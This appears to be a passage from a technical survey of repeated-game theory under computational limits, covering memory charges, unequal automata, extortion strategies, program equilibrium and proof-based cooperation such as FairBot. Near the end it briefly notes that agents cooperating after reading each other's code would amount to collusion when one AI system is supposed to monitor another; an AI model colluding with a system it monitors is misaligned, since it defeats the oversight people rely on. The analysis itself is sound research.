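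A charge on memory meant to support cooperation should therefore leave enough states free for punishment. Suppose two states are free in a game of N rounds without discounting, and each additional state carries a charge of c points for the whole game. Against grim, a player needs N states to defect only in the last round. This defection gains 2 points but adds c(N − 2) in charges, so two grim machines are in equilibrium if c ≥ 2/(N − 2). For 100 rounds, a charge of about 0.02 points per state is enough.

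The size of the charge needed also depends on whether it applies to bits or states. A program can store a count of 100 rounds in 7 bits, while grim needs one bit to record whether the opponent has defected. If the first bit is free, the charge on the other six must be at least a third of a point each to make counting unprofitable. For a million rounds, the count takes 20 bits, and the charge must be about 0.11 points per bit, compared with about two millionths of a point per state. The charge per bit has to be far higher because a small number of bits can represent a very large number of states.

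As with caps, mutual defection remains an equilibrium under any of these charges, because no strategy is cheaper than always-defect.

### Limits on program size

A limit on program length is easier to relate to actual software than a limit on the number of states. *On Play by Means of Computing Machines* (Megiddo and Wigderson, 1986) extended Neyman's result to Turing machines of limited size. According to Chen and colleagues, the cooperation in this extension is only approximate, and the proof relies on an unproved hypothesis.

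Chen and colleagues also report a sharper result from Lacôte's 2005 paper. Lacôte measures a strategy by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can play it. Players can sustain cooperation in a finitely repeated game if and only if at least one player's strategy has a Kolmogorov complexity substantially smaller than the number of rounds.

A limit of this size presumably works because players use up each other's program space with complicated patterns, as they use up states under Neyman's larger caps. It can't work by preventing programs from counting rounds, since even a very short program can count to a million. Using up program space would also explain the threshold, because a program slightly longer than N bits can contain a separate move for each of N rounds, so no fixed sequence of moves is too complicated for it.

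For 1,000 rounds, the program must be substantially shorter than 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. This limit is looser than the caps in the previous section, but still tiny compared with ordinary software. The result would cover a one-gigabyte program, which is small for a language model, only in games much longer than 8 billion rounds. The limit would be simple to check, because a regulator would only need to cap the length of the actual program. Nobody can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary strategy (the length of the shortest program that implements it), but it can't exceed that cap.

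Chen and colleagues studied limits on running time and storage. In one of their models, a player stores a fixed number of bits and updates them after each of the opponent's moves. They describe this as the typical way to program a game-playing AI, since going back over the whole history before every move would take too much computation. Assuming a conjecture in complexity theory, they proved that the best reply to one version of such a strategy can require a program larger than the strategy's own by more than any constant factor. So two players with the same limit may be unable to exploit each other fully, even if someone has worked out how.

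In infinitely repeated games, these limits create equilibria that would not exist among unlimited players. Some strategies do badly against an opponent with unlimited computing power but well against a limited one, so they can become stable once both players know about the limit. In Rubinstein's result, by contrast, a charge removes equilibria. But the new equilibria are not necessarily more cooperative.

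Cooperation is also possible when one or both players are perceptrons rather than automata or general programs. A perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, computes a weighted sum of features of the history and chooses its move according to whether the sum exceeds a threshold. If one player in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma uses an automaton and the other a perceptron, they can cooperate in almost every round in equilibrium, provided both machines are simple enough. This holds even when the automaton has more states than there are rounds. Two sufficiently simple perceptrons can also cooperate in most rounds.

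*Perceptrons Play the Repeated Prisoners-Dilemma* (Cho, 1995) proved a folk theorem for perceptrons with a single processing unit. These perceptrons can do little more than track how often an opponent has made each move and respond to those frequencies, so punishment doesn't seem to need much computation. Perceptrons and automata can play different sets of strategies, and neither set contains the other. The theorem therefore suggests that cooperation under computational limits is not specific to limits on an automaton's number of states.

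### When counting takes time

Mor and Rosenschein limit only the players' speed, not their memory or program size. The game lasts for N ticks of a clock, and at each tick a player can cooperate, defect or wait. If neither waits, they get the usual payoffs. If only one waits, both get 0, and if both wait, they get slightly less than 0. Each comparison a player makes, such as checking a counter against a number, takes one tick.

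Players who could compute instantly would never wait, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. They would be playing the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known horizon, and would defect throughout.

Slow players can sustain cooperation with a version of grim that treats waiting as a defection. Grim makes one comparison per tick, to check the opponent's last move, and the model allows a player to make that comparison and move in the same tick. A player who wants to defect only at the end must also compare a counter with N. This second comparison takes another tick, during which the player makes no move. The opponent treats the wait as a defection and defects for the rest of the game.

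With the standard payoffs, a player who cooperates throughout a ten-tick game against grim earns 30. A player who cooperates for eight ticks, checks the counter in the ninth and defects in the tenth earns 24 + 0 + 1 = 25. Even if the opponent ignored the delay, the total would be only 24 + 0 + 5 = 29, because the player loses 3 points by checking the counter and gains only 2 by defecting. Mor and Rosenschein proved that a fully cooperative equilibrium exists whenever the payoff for mutual cooperation is greater than 0.

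The players must learn N only when the game begins, and must have finite memory or finite time to prepare. Otherwise a player could write a strategy in advance for every possible game length and use the right one without counting during play.

The assumption that a comparison takes as long as a round is much harder to satisfy. Mor and Rosenschein state it more exactly in a footnote, where they limit a player to fewer than log₂ N binary operations per tick, or fewer than 20 in a game of a million ticks. A modern 3-gigahertz processor can compare two 64-bit numbers, which can hold any count up to about 18 billion billion, in about a third of a nanosecond. If each round lasts a microsecond, the processor can make thousands of these comparisons per round. In the ten-tick game, a player that could check the counter without missing a move would cooperate nine times, defect once and earn 32.

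Agents built on language models are much slower, but the software around a model can count rounds while the model is working or a message is in transit. An agent could also set a timer for the last round. A designer could make the assumption hold again by allowing each agent only a handful of operations per move, but the agent could then do almost nothing else.

Mor and Rosenschein suggest that an opponent who spends too long computing is probably planning to defect. A delay could also come from a slow network or a difficult but legitimate task, and the grim strategy would punish the delay permanently.

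The option of leaving a partner partly addresses this. Players who leave wait for a random match with a new partner. A strategy called opt-for-tat cooperates as long as the partner does and leaves as soon as the partner defects or waits. Let q be the smallest chance that a new partner is cooperative, and r the average number of ticks lost in changing partners. With the standard payoffs, a player using opt-for-tat can then expect at least

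3N − 3(r + 1)/q.

If half of the potential partners are cooperative and each change takes two ticks, a player loses at most 18 points on average while finding a good partner. Over 1,000 ticks, the player can expect at least 2,982 points, compared with 3,000 from uninterrupted cooperation.

However, changing partners must take some time. At the standard payoffs, a defector who could do it instantly would exploit a new cooperator at every tick and earn 5 points each time. If changing takes r ticks, the defector earns 5 points in the time a cooperator would earn 3(r + 1), so a delay of one tick is enough to make cooperation better, by 6 points to 5. But Mor and Rosenschein's proof that leaving a partner who waits is always worthwhile assumes instant rematching, which they call unjustifiable in any realistic setting.

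Their practical proposals concern software agents that exchange information, such as agents that search the internet for articles or pass on advertisements. They recommend that designers place enough cooperative agents in the environment from the start and tell users that these agents exist. They advise users to divide information into small packets, keep sending as long as the other side does, and look for another partner when a packet fails to arrive in time. Small packets limit what an agent can lose to a single defection. None of these measures requires comparisons to be slow, so they could still be useful for agents that can count to the last round without penalty.

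## Theorems on players with unequal capacity

A developer who limits one agent has no control over the other agents that agent meets, and two agents that start with equal limits may not stay equal. How much a stronger player can gain from the difference depends on the game. In games where players need to be unpredictable, a large enough gap in memory lets the stronger player win almost every round. In the prisoner's dilemma the gap matters much less, and the weaker player sometimes gets the higher payoff.

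### Matching pennies between unequal machines

Suppose a weaker player with n states and a stronger player with m states play matching pennies forever, and the weaker player wins when the coins match. Each player may choose its machine at random before the game, but the machines don't randomise during play. The weaker player's security level is 0 if it can stay unpredictable and −1 if it can't.

Ben-Porath proved that the weaker player's average payoff approaches 0 as both machines grow, provided the stronger machine's number of states, m, is subexponential in the weaker machine's number, n. In the limit, even n^100 states give the stronger player no advantage. But if m is large enough, the weaker player averages no more than −1. In the proof, the stronger player's machine first identifies the opposing machine and then beats it, which takes n states for each possible n-state machine. There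 are about 10^23 machines with ten states, so this takes about 10^24 states when n is ten.

The weaker player protects itself from a subexponential opponent by tossing a coin n times before the game and repeating the resulting sequence of moves forever. Its machine needs one state per move and ignores the opponent. At the start of each repetition, the stronger player's machine is in one of its m states. That state determines how the machine will respond to the moves that follow, so each state amounts to one rule for predicting n coin tosses.

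Suppose n is 1,000 and m is a million. The chance that a given rule wins at least 600 of the 1,000 rounds is less than 1 in a billion. Even if all million states give different rules, the chance that any of them does so well is less than 1 in 1,000. The stronger player therefore almost certainly averages less than 0.2 per round, despite having a thousand times as many states. This protection fails when m grows exponentially with n, because the stronger player then has enough rules for one to be right by luck.

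The weaker player also has to keep its sequence secret, because an opponent who knew it could play the opposite with only n states. A player with many more states than its opponent doesn't need secrecy. Neyman showed that if the opponent has m states and m log m is a negligible fraction of n, one fixed sequence of n moves keeps every such opponent from gaining an advantage.

These results apply to machines that are deterministic once the game begins. A one-state machine that tosses a coin in every round averages 0 against any opponent, so an agent with a random number generator that others can't read needs no memory to protect itself in this game.

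### Guessing the weaker player's loop

Neyman found a way for the stronger player to win with far fewer states than Ben-Porath's method requires. Its machine contains a long list of random guesses. Each guess consists of n moves that the weaker player might make next and a point in that sequence to return to afterwards. The machine then proceeds as follows:

1. It plays the opposite of each guessed move.
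2. If the weaker player makes a different move from the one guessed, the machine goes on to the next guess in its list.
3. If all n moves are right, the machine returns to the chosen point in the sequence and keeps using the same guess until it fails.

While the guesses are right, the stronger player's moves depend only on the weaker player's moves. The weaker player's next state then depends only on its current state, so a weaker player with n states must start repeating itself within n rounds. If the guess also has the right return point, the stronger player wins every round from then on.

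For example, suppose a three-state machine repeats heads, tails, tails. The chance of guessing its next three moves is 1/8 and the chance of guessing the return point is 1/3, so each attempt succeeds with probability 1/24. Against any n-state machine, the probability is at least 1/(n·2^n).

The stronger player needs K·n²·2^n states and a game of at least K²·n³·2^n rounds. The constant K depends on how close to −1 the weaker player's average has to be. Setting K to 10 brings the average down to about −0.8 or lower, and gives the following figures.

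| Weaker player's states | Average attempts needed (at most) | Stronger player's states | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,240 | 1.02 million | 102 million rounds |
| 20 | 21 million | 4.2 billion | 839 billion rounds |

The game must be long enough for the slowest possible search. But most guesses fail within a couple of rounds, so the average search takes no more than about 20,000 rounds against an opponent with ten states and 42 million against one with twenty. The stronger player loses almost nothing by searching, since it wins about half of the rounds while guessing.

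Neyman and Spencer examined what happens when m is close to 2^n. Above this size the stronger player can predict nearly every move, but with 1.999^n states it already holds the weaker player's average close to −1. In games with more than two moves, the base of the exponential is the number of moves available to the player with fewer. Neyman and Spencer left open how the average falls from 0 towards −1 when the gap between m and n is exponential but smaller.

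An exponential gap in states can be a small gap in memory. A player with 20 states needs 5 bits to store its current state, and a player with 4.2 billion states needs 32 bits. But the required gap grows quickly, because the stronger player needs roughly as many bits as the weaker player has states. A player with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 states, and no opponent could have that many bits, since the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

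That comparison makes the weaker player look safer than it is. To play a random sequence of 2 × 10^90 moves, it would need a program containing the whole sequence. A real program would have to generate its moves from a short formula, which an opponent with enough computing time might work out. For ordinary software, the weaker player's safety therefore depends more on how hard its moves are to predict than on how many states it has.

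### Unequal recall and groups of players

In 1988, Ehud Lehrer proved a similar result for recall. When the weaker player recalls the last n rounds and the stronger player the last m, the weaker player keeps its fair average as long as m is subexponential in n.

The weaker player again repeats a random sequence, but it now has no counter and must work out its place from its last n moves, which it can do if no run of n moves occurs twice. With a recall of three rounds, for example, a player can repeat the eight moves HHHTHTTT, because all eight runs of three moves are different. With a recall of 20, the sequence can be up to about a million moves long. An opponent that predicts each move by looking back one full repetition would then need to recall a million rounds. Neyman's version of the proof shows that random sequences whose length is subexponential in n almost never contain the same run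 of n moves twice.

Neyman showed that even an opponent with no limit gains almost nothing over a player with a recall of n if the game is shorter than a certain exponential function of n. *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) gives an explicit formula for the average payoff in long games, based on the payoffs in a single round, the number of rounds and each player's recall.

With three or more players, much smaller gaps in capacity can matter. In one of Neyman's examples, two players want to punish a third. If they randomise independently, they can hold the third player to an average payoff of 5. If they coordinate their random moves in a way the third player can't predict, they can hold it to 4. They can do this if the third player has n states and n log n is negligible compared with the number of states each punisher has. A group of agents with moderately larger memories could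 therefore punish a smaller agent more severely than equals could, even though none of them could outguess it alone. For players with limited recall, Bavly and Peretz (2019) found in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* that the extent to which the punishers can coordinate is at most proportional to the ratio of their recall to the target's.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma is different

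In the prisoner's dilemma, the weaker player can guarantee itself its security level of 1 however large the gap in capacity, because always-defect needs only one state. Neyman and Spencer give a folk theorem for infinitely repeated games between machines of very unequal size. For the prisoner's dilemma, the set of equilibrium payoffs is the same as for machines of equal size.

That set still includes very unequal outcomes. If the stronger player exploits the weaker one in two rounds out of three and both cooperate in the other, the stronger player averages 4.33 and the weaker player averages 1. The set also includes the reverse, with the weaker player averaging 4.33. Capacity alone doesn't determine which of these outcomes the players reach.

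In some other games, a gap in capacity could undermine cooperation by weakening the threats that sustain it. Some punishments work only if the punished player can't predict them. An opponent with exponentially more states can predict the weaker player's punishing moves and play the best reply to each. The stronger player's security level then rises, and any agreement that gives it less than that is no longer an equilibrium.

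When the prisoner's dilemma has a known last round, a cap on the smaller player's capacity can be enough to sustain cooperation. A penalty for using memory can also work when it applies to only one player. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes an equilibrium in which the penalized player uses tit-for-tat. The other player can use memory without penalty, so it counts the rounds and defects only in the last one. Over 100 rounds at the standard payoffs, ignoring discounting, the unpenalized player earns 302 points and the penalized player earns 297, only 3 fewer than if both had cooperated in every round.

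However, the charge must be larger than when both players are charged. The charged player knows that the other will defect in round N, so it would like to defect in both round N − 1 and round N. With the payoffs that Halpern and Pass used, each of these defections gains 2 points before discounting. The charge must therefore be at least 2δ^(N−1) + 2δ^N, compared with 2δ^N when both players are charged. For 100 rounds and δ = 0.99, that is 1.47 points instead of 0.73.

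### How a weaker player can exploit a stronger one

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied a player without limits facing one that must use a finite automaton. They assumed that the automaton is connected, meaning that it can get from any state to any other. The unlimited player then has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every such automaton. That player can learn how the automaton behaves and then play the best reply, because no early mistake can permanently rule out a good outcome.

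If the weaker player knows that its opponent will always end up playing the best reply, it can choose a machine against which the opponent does best by accepting a bad deal. Gilboa and Samet, whose paper is subtitled *The Tyranny of the Weak*, call this blackmail. The following four-state machine, which starts in state 1, blackmails its opponent at the standard payoffs.

| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
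|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Defect | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Defect | 3 | 4 |

An opponent that always cooperates alternates between 3 points and 0, averaging 1.5. If it defects whenever the machine is in state 1, it gets 5 points but must then cooperate three times for 0 points before the machine cooperates again, so it averages 1.25. If it always defects, it averages 1. The best reply is therefore to cooperate in every round, and the four-state machine then averages 4.

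The machine wins because its owner has committed to it. If a stronger player could credibly refuse such deals, the owner would have no incentive to offer them. Blackmail also fails if the owner would replace the machine as soon as an opponent refused. A computational cap can help make the commitment credible, because it may leave an agent unable to play a more accommodating strategy. Limiting an agent may therefore let it exploit more capable ones, which a developer using limits for safety would not want.

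Players have nothing to bargain over in matching pennies and other games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Gilboa and Samet showed that in these games the unlimited player can drive any finite automaton, connected or not, down to its pure security level.

### The cost of learning an opponent's strategy

Some automata, such as Grim, are not connected. Grim never returns to cooperation after a defection, so a player that defects once to test it permanently loses its cooperation. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call such strategies vengeful. They judge a strategy's performance against vengeful strategies by comparing it only with others that make the same moves during an initial grace period. By this weaker standard, a single program can eventually do as well as possible against every finite automaton.

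In the prisoner's dilemma, the grace period can be very long. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that defects until its opponent enters a password, which is a particular sequence of cooperations and defections. It then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. If the automaton has n states, the password can be n − 1 moves long, and any search method will fail to find some password of that length in the first 2^(n−1) rounds. With 21 states, the opponent may spend over a million rounds earning at most 1 point per round before it can exploit the automaton. With 31 states, the opponent may need over a billion rounds.

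In matching pennies, Fortnow and Whang's method beats any finite automaton after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the automaton's size. The opponent can win 1 in any round by predicting the automaton's move, so the automaton can't hide a reward. Each round the opponent loses also gives it information. The method plays a test sequence and uses the responses to identify the automaton's state, then builds a list of winning moves from that state. If a prediction fails, the method adds moves to the test sequence to distinguish two states that the sequence had failed to tell apart. An automaton with 20 states has only 190 pairs of states, so this happens at most 190 times.

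This method is faster than Neyman's because it learns from earlier rounds instead of guessing afresh. Storing what it learns takes space polynomial in the number of the automaton's states, which fits the exponential gap in states that Ben-Porath and Neyman found.

The contrast is sharper when the opponent is a polynomial-time program. In matching pennies, a player can list all such programs, assume it faces the first until it loses a round, then move to the second, and so on. It eventually reaches the right program and wins every round after that, but a program only 100 bytes long could have up to about 10^240 others before it in the list.

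Fortnow and Whang construct a polynomial-time program for the repeated prisoner's dilemma against which no computable strategy can earn the highest possible payoff. The program plays in phases, each about as long as all the earlier ones combined. It compares its opponent's past behaviour with that of each possible program, and defects for a whole phase when it finds a match. Every computable opponent matches infinitely often. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, this limits the opponent's long-run average to at most 2.5, measured as the lowest level to which its average keeps returning. An uncomputable strategy could earn 4.

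### The extra resources a best reply needs

A player with only a modest advantage may also be unable to find or carry out the best reply to a weaker opponent. Chen and colleagues proved that finding the best reply to a polynomial-time strategy is NP-complete. They also considered opponents that can solve NP-complete problems instantly. Finding the best reply to these opponents belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe is harder still.

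Memory limits are somewhat easier to overcome. When the opponent can store only a fixed number of bits, a player can find the best reply using memory polynomial in the size of the opponent's strategy, although this may take a great deal of time. These results are for the worst case. The best reply to tit-for-tat or grim is easy to find, so a weaker player gets this protection only by using a strategy designed to make the best reply hard to find.

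Chen and colleagues also showed how a small increase in capacity can break an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. In the first round, one player lets its opponent choose between an easy and a hard option. The hard option has a higher payoff, but it requires the opponent to keep answering questions that take more computing time than the current limit allows, and the first player defects permanently after a wrong answer. Under that limit, the opponent takes the easy option and neither player has a reason to change strategy. If the limit rises enough for the opponent to answer the questions, the opponent gains by switching to the hard option.

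Even a polynomial increase in computing power can change which equilibria exist. For example, an equilibrium may exist when players can use about t² steps of computation in round t but disappear when they can use t³. Other equilibria appear only under the higher limit. A designer who relied on a particular equilibrium would therefore have to check that it still exists after even a moderate increase in computing power.

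### Extortion with one round of memory

A player doesn't need a large memory to exploit an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) introduces strategies that use only the outcome of the last round and force a fixed relationship between the two players' average payoffs.

In the following example, the extortioner's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does. In the first column, the extortioner's move comes before the opponent's.

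| Last round | Extortioner's payoff minus 1 | Three times (opponent's payoff minus 1) | Difference | Chance that extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 6 | −4 | 22/26 |
| C, D | −1 | 12 | −13 | 13/26 |
| D, C | 4 | −3 | 7 | 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After a round in which both cooperated, the extortioner's chance of cooperating falls from 1 to 22/26, a change of −4/26. After it cooperated and the opponent defected, its chance falls from 1 to 13/26, a change of −13/26. After it defected on a cooperator, its chance rises from 0 to 7/26, and after mutual defection it stays at 0. Each change equals the figure in the "Difference" column divided by 26. Over a long game these changes must average to zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The differences in payoff must therefore also average to zero, whatever the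 opponent does.

The opponent earns most by always cooperating, which gives it an average of 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. An opponent that gradually adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff therefore tends towards full cooperation, which benefits the extortioner more. An opponent that recognises the extortion can refuse by always defecting, which reduces both averages to 1. Two such extortioners also average 1 each.

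A player who remembers only the previous round can even fix the opponent's average payoff exactly. To hold it at 2, the player can cooperate with probability 2/3 if both players cooperated in that round or only the opponent did, with probability 1/3 if both defected, and never if only the opponent defected.

Press and Dyson also showed that a longer memory gives no advantage against a fixed strategy that remembers only the last round. A long-memory opponent cooperates with some frequency after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. If a player who remembers only the last round replaced this opponent and cooperated at random with the same four frequencies, both sides' long-run average payoffs would be the same, because the fixed strategy never responds to anything older than the last round.

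A longer memory can still help a player work out which strategy it is facing, treat different opponents differently, or count to a known last round and defect.

Extortion can also work against people. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played against extortionate or generous computer strategies. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. These strategies had very little memory, so a low cap on recall would not have prevented the extortion. Only trials with real models can settle whether more capable language models exploit weaker ones.

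### Who gains from a gap in capacity

| Game | Gap in capacity | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, deterministic machines | Subexponential in the weaker player's states or recall | Neither player, in the limit |
| Matching pennies, deterministic machines | About 2^n states or more against n | The stronger player, which wins nearly every round of a long enough game |
| Matching pennies, fresh coin toss each round | Any | Neither player |
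| Punishment by a group of players | More than roughly n log n states for each punisher against n | The group, if coordination makes its punishment more severe |
| Prisoner's dilemma without a known end | Any | Either player or neither, but both can guarantee an average of 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a known end | Only one player pays for memory | The player with free memory, by defecting in the last round |
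| Prisoner's dilemma against a committed automaton | Unlimited player against a few states | The weaker player, if it commits to a blackmailing machine |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a fixed strategy with one round of memory | Longer memory against one round | The extortioner, if the fixed strategy is extortionate and the opponent gives in |

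## Theorems in which cooperation needs enough computation

The limits described so far support cooperation by preventing agents from doing something, usually counting to the last round. Other ways to achieve cooperation need agents that can do more. Agents that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where no later punishment is possible, but they need enough computation to work out what the other will do.

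### Programs that compare their code

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers two owners who each submit a program to play a single-round game. Each program receives the other's text before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither owner can gain by submitting a different one.

Suppose both owners submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each owner then earns 3. An owner who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as it is under a cap.

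Comparing two texts takes little computation, but if one owner adds a comment to the code or writes the same program in another language, both programs defect. Like the business cards in the 1994 construction, this method works only if the owners agree on every detail beforehand.

Even this simple test can fail if computation is penalized too heavily. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, multiplies a player's payoff by a factor δ for each step its program takes, and suggests a δ of about 1 − 10^−12. If the comparison takes t steps, cooperating earns 3δ^t, while defecting at once earns about 1. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if δ^t is at least 1/3, which allows about 1.1 trillion steps. If the penalty per step were a million times larger, the limit would be about 1.1 million steps. Fortnow's penalty has to stay below a maximum to sustain cooperation,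 whereas Halpern and Pass needed a penalty on memory above some minimum to sustain tit-for-tat.

### Programs that simulate each other

A program could avoid the need for identical code by simulating its opponent and copying the simulated move. But two programs that simulate each other would never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the simulation. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, until one cooperates immediately. Every program earlier in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate.

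The chain contains 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. At that ε, a computational limit of 20 runs would cut off about 36% of chains, and a limit of 100 runs would cut off 0.6%. A larger ε shortens the chain but makes the program easier to exploit, since an opponent that always defects earns 1 + 4ε. With three players, each program has two others to simulate, and the number of simulations can grow without end if ε is below 1/2.

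### Programs that search for a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced programs that cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will cooperate. They don't need identical code to cooperate with each other, and they never cooperate with a defector, but they have unlimited time to search for proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) showed that programs with a limited proof search can do the same.

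Critch's program, FairBot, searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs are written in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard system for reasoning about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. If the system proves only true statements, no defector can exploit FairBot.

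When two FairBots meet, both cooperate if k is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that about 95% of roughly 100 computer science students and faculty predicted that both searches would fail.

The explanation is a bounded version of Löb's theorem. The original theorem, from 1955, concerns statements that would be true if they were provable. If a formal system can prove that a statement has this property, it can prove the statement itself. For two FairBots with the same limit, the argument runs as follows, where a "short" proof is one much shorter than k characters:

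1. If some proof of up to k characters shows that the FairBots cooperate, both find it and cooperate. This follows from their code.
2. A standard technique in logic makes it possible to write a sentence S that refers to itself and means "If S has a short proof, the FairBots cooperate."
3. Suppose S has a short proof. A somewhat longer proof can check that proof line by line and so establish that it exists. Combining this with S gives a proof that the FairBots cooperate. If it fits within k characters, they find it and cooperate.
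4. Step 3 has shown that if S has a short proof, the FairBots cooperate. That is what S means, so the argument so far is a proof of S.
5. If k is large enough, this proof of S is itself short. By step 3, the FairBots therefore cooperate.

The self-referring sentence replaces the endless chain in which each program reasons about the other's reasoning.

Steps 3 and 5 fail if k is too small. The proofs have a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of digits in k, because k appears in them. Suppose the longest proof takes 10,000 characters plus 100 for each binary digit of k. Then a k of 5,000 is too small, while any k of 11,400 or more is enough. The real threshold is unknown. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the result in the proof-checking language Lean, but shows only that a threshold exists.

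### When more computation leads to defection

Critch and colleagues also studied FairBot's mirror image, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The table shows how the limit changes the outcome, with the first program's move listed first.

| Programs | Limit too small to find any proof | Limit large enough |
|---|---|---|
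| FairBot and FairBot | Defect, defect | Cooperate, cooperate |
| FairBot and always-cooperate | Defect, cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, defect |
| CUPOD and always-defect | Cooperate, defect | Defect, defect |
| FairBot and CUPOD | Defect, cooperate | Defect, cooperate |

With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD can't write down a proof that always-defect will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects. But two CUPODs with a large limit also defect against each other, by the same argument that shows two FairBots cooperate.

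The last row was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it. In their formal system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into CUPOD, so their proof searches either both succeed or both fail, and the two programs make opposite moves. No opponent can exploit FairBot, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

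More computation therefore helps cooperation only if the agents defect when they are unsure. To predict the effect of a limit, a designer would need to know what each agent does when its search fails.

### Unequal limits

Critch proved that two FairBots cooperate whenever both their limits exceed a common threshold, even if the limits differ, and that the same holds for different programs that follow FairBot's basic rule. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also reports that the various proof-based programs are compatible with each other.

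A more capable opponent can't exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too, whereas in the repeated game with a known end, extra memory lets a player defect in the last round. Critch's theorem, however, requires FairBot's search limit to grow slightly faster than in proportion to the length of the opponent's code. A FairBot limited to short proofs may therefore defect against a long program that would have cooperated.

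Equal limits may also be too low for some pairs. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Against FairBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. But to cooperate in return, FairBot has to prove that the search fails, and a proof that no proof of up to k characters exists may itself need more than k characters. Whether it fits within the limit depends on an open question in logic. If it doesn't, FairBot defects and gets 5, while the other program gets 0.

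### Objections to proof-based cooperation

One objection is that searching for proofs takes too long. There are about 10^1,806 strings of 1,000 characters in a 64-character alphabet, so FairBot could never try them all. Duclaux and colleagues established their outcomes by reasoning about the programs because running them was impractical. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they can finish in a fraction of a second, but someone would have to supply that proof in advance. The programs could still differ in other ways. Critch and colleagues also conjecture that an ordinary computer could run a FairBot that uses modern search methods.

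The agents also need to reason in compatible ways. According to Critch and colleagues, they must be able to represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. They don't need to be certain of each other's moves. If each agent cooperates with probability q after proving that the other does so with at least that probability, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or 90% when q is 0.95.

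A harder requirement is that each agent can read the code that determines the other's behaviour. For an agent built on a neural network, that code includes billions of numerical weights, and no one can yet prove from them what the agent will do. Partial information may be enough for a weaker kind of cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight kinds of program that received incomplete information about their opponents. In one set of simulations, the programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing a suitable partner. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, the only equilibria were mutual defection, but at 48% every simulated population reached full cooperation. This cooperation would be collusion in some settings, such as when one AI system is supposed to monitor another.

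Language models can read ordinary strategy code without formal proofs, but this also takes computation. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 40% to 80% when told to reason step by step, so a tight limit on reasoning could have made its predictions useless. Models were also less accurate on strategies that randomise. An agent relying on such predictions would sometimes cooperate with a defector by mistake, and so would lose FairBot's protection against exploitation.

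### Learners that test promises

Agents with limited computation can also come to cooperate in single-round games without reading code. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe agents that face a long series of decisions and care only about the reward from the current one. Each agent considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an action and promise a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

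- Its own estimates of its rewards must not be too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of what was promised.

One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has accumulated. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth and lose influence.

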